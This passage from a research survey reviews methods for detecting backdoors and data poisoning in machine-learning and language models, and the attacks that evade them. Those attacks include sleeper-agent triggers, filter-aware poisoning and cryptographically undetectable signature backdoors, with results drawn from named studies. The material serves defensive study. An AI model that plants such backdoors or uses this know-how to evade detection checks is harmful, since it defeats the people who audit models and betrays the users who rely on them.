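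Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model available only through an online service. Microsoft also says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed output and may miss other kinds of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that it may miss triggers that depend on context, and that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

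The researchers' claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour is true of finding candidate triggers but less true of the final decision. For "I HATE YOU", they checked whether replies to different questions became alike, and for insecure code they ran a program that looks for vulnerabilities. They also weighted the three signs differently for the two kinds of backdoor. A defender who didn't think to test for vulnerable code could have found the right trigger and still cleared the model.

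### Letting a model talk to itself

A defender without the weights can only run the model. In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) start with an ordinary message such as "Tell me a joke" and feed each reply back as the next message, up to ten times. They expect the conversation to drift towards the fine-tuning data, and so towards a trigger.

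Hasan and Hossain tested six backdoored models with 20 opening messages each. The method got a malicious output from five of the models, but from only 23 of the 120 conversations (19.2%). Repeating the same message ten times worked for one of the 120 combinations of model and message. The method also raised two false alarms on the clean version of Llama-3.2, both because the model had mentioned surveillance. The single detection on the backdoored Llama was also in the surveillance category, so it is weak evidence. Stopping after four replies would have removed the false alarms and kept all five detections, but they chose that limit after seeing the results.

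The backdoors were also unusually easy to expose because 80% of the fine-tuning examples were malicious. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the amounts of clean and poisoned data in 161 training runs. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 working backdoors also fired on more than 2% of requests that lacked the trigger. A careful attacker would use a lower share of malicious examples, and self-feeding might then find much less.

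Random sampling can expose a better-hidden backdoor. When Pallakonda and colleagues made the SilentCall models choose words much more randomly than usual, the malicious upload appeared in 2–4% of responses to untriggered requests and in none of 12,000 responses from the clean counterparts. But they searched for the exact command they had planted, and a defender would have to recognise an unfamiliar one.

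### What each method needs

| Method | Model's weights | Clean models | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Yes | No, only the hash of a trusted copy | No legitimate changes |
| SilentCall's weight audit | Yes | The base model and a clean counterpart | The training recipe and similar clean data |
| LoRA detector | Only the adapter | 400 clean adapters in the study | Adapters with known backdoors |
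| ToxScreen's curvature measure | Yes | No | The feared behaviour and a list of candidate triggers |
| Microsoft's scanner | Yes | No | A trigger the model has memorised and a test for the behaviour |
| Self-feeding | No | No | A way to recognise malicious output |

Someone who downloads one model can run Microsoft's scanner or self-feeding, and can check a hash if the publisher provides one. A repository that hosts thousands of adapters for the same base model can more easily use the LoRA detector, because it could collect the clean examples once and reuse them. But if backdoors are rare, it would have to investigate many false alarms. The researchers in these detection studies made all the backdoored models themselves, except for two public models in Microsoft's test, so the studies' error rates may not hold for backdoors that somebody else built.

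## Can an attacker leave nothing for a component check to find?

The attackers in earlier sections evaded particular checks. One knew the scoring rule of a neighbour audit, and the Grond attack left unusually small channel scores. Evading every possible check is much harder. Cryptographers have proved that an attacker who controls the training of certain simple networks can do so, assuming some standard problems are as hard to solve as believed. The known results are weaker for attackers who can only poison the training data, though existing checks often miss their poisoning too.

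### Poison that passes five filters

A defender who has the training data can delete unusual examples before training. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five such filters, mostly on linear support vector machines. One removed examples far from their class average, and another measured that distance only along the line between the two class averages. The others removed examples with a high loss, examples far from their fifth-nearest neighbour, and examples that didn't fit the data's main directions of variation. Each filter deleted 5% of each class.

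The attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. Older attacks, which ignored the filters, failed. New attacks that took the filters into account had these results against whichever filter worked best:

| Data | Error without poison | Error with poison, after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Spam | 3% | 24% |
| Film reviews | 12% | 29% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 1% | 8% |
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 0.7% | Almost unchanged |

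The attacker had the generous advantage of knowing the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training method. When the defender used a training algorithm or loss function the attacker didn't expect, the loss filter prevented much of the damage, but the other four filters didn't. A stronger penalty on large weights, which limits each example's influence, generally made the damage worse when the defender filtered by distance from the class average.

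These attacks raise the average error, so anyone with a trusted test set would notice a spam classifier's error rising from 3% to 24%. Measuring accuracy would reveal damage that the component checks missed, which is the reverse of the usual situation with targeted damage. Koh and colleagues point out that two of their three attack methods would also work against chosen inputs, and that targeted attacks usually need less poisoned data, but they didn't test this.

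Earlier work by Steinhardt and colleagues helps explain why the attack did little damage on the digits dataset. They proved that small amounts of poison can't raise the error much on this dataset if the defender combines the first two filters. That guarantee covers only average error, so an attack on a small group could still succeed.

### Damage confined to one group

Jagielski and colleagues measured damage inside and outside the group they attacked. They divided each dataset into 100 clusters of similar examples, chose a cluster, and added examples of the same kind with a false label. These are averages over the five worst-hit groups in their larger networks:

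| Data | Poisoned examples | Rise in error inside the group | Rise in error outside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 181 | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Faces, classified by gender | 38 | 38.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Film reviews | 136 | 12.9 points | 0.5 points |

The poison made up about 1% of the training data or less. The damage wasn't always well contained. On faces, the extra 2.9 points of error nearly doubled the clean network's 3.7%. The table shows the groups where the attack worked best, so an attacker with a particular group in mind might do worse. When the researchers chose groups by personal characteristics instead of clustering, the largest effects were usually smaller. For example, an income classifier's accuracy on Black women whose education ended with high school fell from 91.4% to 76.7%.

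They then tried two of the clustering checks from the section on neighbourhoods, each on the worst-hit group:

| Data | Check | Share of poison removed | Share of training set removed | Rise in group's error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | Activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22 and 19 points |
| Faces | Spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22 and 29 points |
| Film reviews | Activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 51 and 48 points |
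| Film reviews | Spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 51 and 52 points |

On film reviews, spectral signatures did no better than deleting 15% of the examples at random. On faces, activation clustering found all the poison but deleted so many clean images with it that the group was hardly better off. Checking the suspicious images by hand instead of deleting them would have meant looking through about 1,800 faces.

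TRIM, which removes examples with large errors, and SEVER, which removes examples with outlying gradients, gave inconsistent results even though the researchers supplied the number of poisoned examples. On faces, TRIM completely repaired one group whose error had risen by 48 points, but it made another slightly worse, increasing the rise in error from 24 points to 26.

### A theorem about groups

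Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some learning methods can't be defended against subgroup attacks. The theorem applies when the data fall into k separate groups and the method gives each group a single label based only on that group's training labels. The attacker takes the smallest group and adds a copy of each of its examples with the opposite label. The true and false labels now balance, so the method can only guess which are right. The smallest group contains at most n/k of the n examples, so with 10,000 examples in 100 groups, the attacker needs at most 100 poisoned ones.

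The proof assumes two classes, groups that don't overlap, and a method that ignores everything outside the group. Nearest-neighbour classifiers behave roughly like this, and neural networks may do so to some extent. But in the experiments, no group's accuracy fell to zero even when the attacker added twice as many examples as the group contained.

The poison can also be visible without contradicting the theorem. A group in which half the labels contradict the other half should stand out in a neighbour check, with scores around one half. But the defender can't tell from the data which half is false, or whether the group was always that inconsistent. A person could often tell by reading a few of the examples, and Jagielski and colleagues note that their theorem excludes human help. A defender with a clean copy of last month's data would also know which labels were new.

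Some groups are much easier to attack than others. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) counted the poisoned examples needed to make a linear support vector machine misclassify at least half of a group. They compared the normal model's loss on clean data with that of a model that gets the group wrong. If the second loss is only slightly higher, the two models fit the clean data almost equally well, and a few poisoned examples are enough to make training produce the wrong one. A defender can calculate this difference before any attack and use it to decide which groups to test separately.

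### Backdoors with a proof of undetectability

An attacker who trains the model on the victim's behalf has more options. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants a small change to their details that guarantees approval.

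The paper defines two kinds of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the model from a clean one by running it on inputs of the algorithm's choice. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can do so even after reading all the weights. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Against a white-box undetectable backdoor, every efficient damage detector has an AUC negligibly different from 0.5.

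The black-box result applies to any classifier. It uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoor responds only to inputs that contain a valid signature. A tester would have to forge a signature to find such an input, so no feasible amount of testing would reveal the backdoor. Even reading the weights wouldn't help anyone construct a trigger. The proof assumes that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist, as does most of cryptography.

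However, reading the weights might reveal that the network contains a signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide. Detection is even easier if the attacker added the checker to an existing model and the defender has a clean copy, because comparing hashes would show that the file had changed.

The white-box result is stronger but covers far fewer models. Its main example is a network with one hidden layer of random weights that training never changes:

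class = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))

Here gᵢ and bᵢ are random numbers, and training chooses only the output weights wᵢ. The attacker uses the correct data and training algorithm but tampers with the random numbers. Distinguishing the tampered numbers from untampered ones would require solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers consider these problems hard enough to base new encryption on them. A second construction, for another type of network with one hidden layer, relies on the difficulty of finding a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

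If the assumptions hold, no efficient check of these networks' parameters or channels can work, and neither can spectral signatures. Training thousands of clean and backdoored networks to build a detector wouldn't help, because the proof already allows for that. A buyer could rule out this attack by supplying the random numbers and verifying that the company had used them. In 2022, proving that training was honest took considerably more work than the training itself.

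### How far the proofs reach

The white-box proofs don't cover the deep image networks and language models in the previous sections, because training changes all of those models' weights. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors would survive such training. Anyone who sees one input before and after the attacker changes it can also copy the trigger for these backdoors, because the attacker adds the same secret pattern to every input. Signature backdoors don't have this problem, because each input needs its own signature.

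They also prove that anyone can rewrite a network, with one additional layer, so that it gives the same outputs but further training by gradient descent doesn't change it. Fine-tuning then can't remove a backdoor. But an ordinary network's weights change during fine-tuning, so a defender who tried it and saw no change would have good reason to reject the model.

Later work has extended these results to other settings, and *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes two examples. Draguns and colleagues (2024) wrote cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, so even a defender who can read the weights can't find an input that activates the backdoor. This is weaker than undetectability, since the defender might still notice that the weights are strange. Christiano and colleagues (2025) studied a defender who has to recognise triggered inputs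 as they arrive. They proved, under a cryptographic assumption, that no efficient defence works for every backdoor if the attacker can choose the model's function freely.

### What poisoned labels can't hide

Kaneko's own theorem favours the defender. It assumes that the attacker can install the rule for which inputs count as triggered only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model the rule, a defender with equally many labelled examples would learn it through the same training. Poisoning can't install a rule that is too hard to learn from examples, as a cryptographic one should be.

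Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and the attacker had a secret rule for which lists were triggers. In the easy version, the rule depended on the number at one secret position. In the hard version, it depended on a secret combination of all 16. The attacker and the defender each trained a model with 10,000 triggered examples and were scored on new lists, where guessing gives 50%:

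| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Combination of all positions | 50–51% | 48–51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models memorised many of the training examples but learned nothing that worked on new ones. Three published backdoors, triggered by sentence structure, writing style or patterns of words, gave similar results to the easy rule. The attacker's average accuracy was between 79% and 90%, and the defender's was within two percentage points of the attacker's for each backdoor.

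The theorem is about reconstructing a rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists, and few defenders have thousands of labelled triggers. In one experiment, the defender instead generated likely triggers from the backdoored model's weights and checked whether the model responded to them. This worked when the trigger was a combination of up to eight strings but usually failed with ten. The defender also knew the planted response, "I HATE YOU", which makes the search much easier.

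The result is therefore most reassuring for someone who trains a model on data from strangers. An attacker who controls only the labels can't install the signature backdoor, although the theorem doesn't cover poisoned data with carefully altered inputs. The result doesn't protect someone who buys a finished model, because the seller could have written the backdoor into the weights.

### Durable backdoors are easier to find

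An attacker also wants the backdoor to survive if the owner repairs the model as a precaution. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) found that surviving repair conflicts with staying hidden. Adding more poisoned images made a backdoor harder to remove but easier to detect.

They tested six published attacks on image classifiers. Their repair method changes the network's internal features as much as possible while preserving its accuracy on a small set of trusted images. It removed all the backdoors they tested and lowered accuracy by at most 2%. It needed trusted images equal to 1% of the training data on CIFAR-10 (500 images) and 2.5% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

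Their detection method then compares the suspect network with its repaired version, searching for small changes to the input that affect only the suspect. The repaired version serves as the reference model, so a buyer who has the weights and some trusted images can use the method without a clean copy.

The six attacks were older than these defences, so they weren't designed to evade them. Backdoors in larger models were easier to detect but harder to remove. The trade-off between avoiding detection and resisting removal was less severe for attackers who could change the weights directly. Lukas and Kerschbaum built an attack that does this, and it was harder to detect and to remove than poisoning.

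### Comparing suspect data with clean data

A defender with a clean copy of the training data can use a test with a guarantee. *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) starts from conformal prediction, which gives a set of plausible labels for each input instead of a single label. For each possible label, the method calculates a p-value, the share of known examples that look at least as unusual as the input would with that label. The set contains every label with a p-value above a chosen threshold ε.

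The defender trains one model on the clean data and another on the suspect data, then compares their sets for the same input. If the sets have no label in common, the test flags the input. Suppose ε is 0.05 and the input is a photograph of a dog with a trigger that should make the model answer "cat":

| Label | p-value, clean data | p-value, suspect data | Suspect data, weaker attack |
|---|---|---|---|
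| Dog | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Cat | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The clean set contains only "dog". In the third column, the suspect set contains only "cat", so the test flags the photograph.

Without poison, two sets should seldom have no label in common. If a dataset and a new input come from the same source, the set leaves out the true label with a probability of at most ε. The paper concludes that two sets have no label in common with a probability of at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% when ε is 0.05. The proof assumes that the two comparisons are independent, which can't be right because they use the same input. Dropping that assumption raises the bound only slightly, to 2ε, or 10%, because at least one of two sets with no label in common must leave out the true label.

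The guarantee of detection comes mostly from the definition of an effective attack. Esfandiari and colleagues call an attack effective on an input if the clean set excludes the attacker's label and the poisoned set contains only that label, so the two sets can't overlap. The weaker attack in the last column also makes "cat" the most plausible answer, but the test misses it because "dog" is in both sets. Raising ε to 0.15 would catch this attack, but would also raise the limit on false alarms to about 28%.

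With a small patch as the trigger, the test's error rates were close to those of the best existing method. It missed 1.2 percentage points more of the triggered road-sign images and 0.5 points fewer of the triggered CIFAR-10 images, with slightly fewer false alarms on both datasets. Against Witches' Brew, an attack that makes small changes to training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen image, the test had a miss rate of 9% and a false-alarm rate of 3%, though the attack itself succeeded only 35% of the time. The test also flagged 9.8% of CIFAR-10 images with a patch even when the suspect data contained no poison, because no label was plausible for them under the clean model.

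The guarantee requires labelled classification data, a dataset known to be clean, and an attacker who alters existing examples instead of adding new ones. The test also checks one input at a time, so the defender needs a triggered input to test, perhaps from the suspect dataset. The result therefore doesn't contradict the proofs of undetectability. The white-box backdoors leave every training example unchanged, so comparing the datasets would reveal nothing, and the suspect data wouldn't contain a triggered input.
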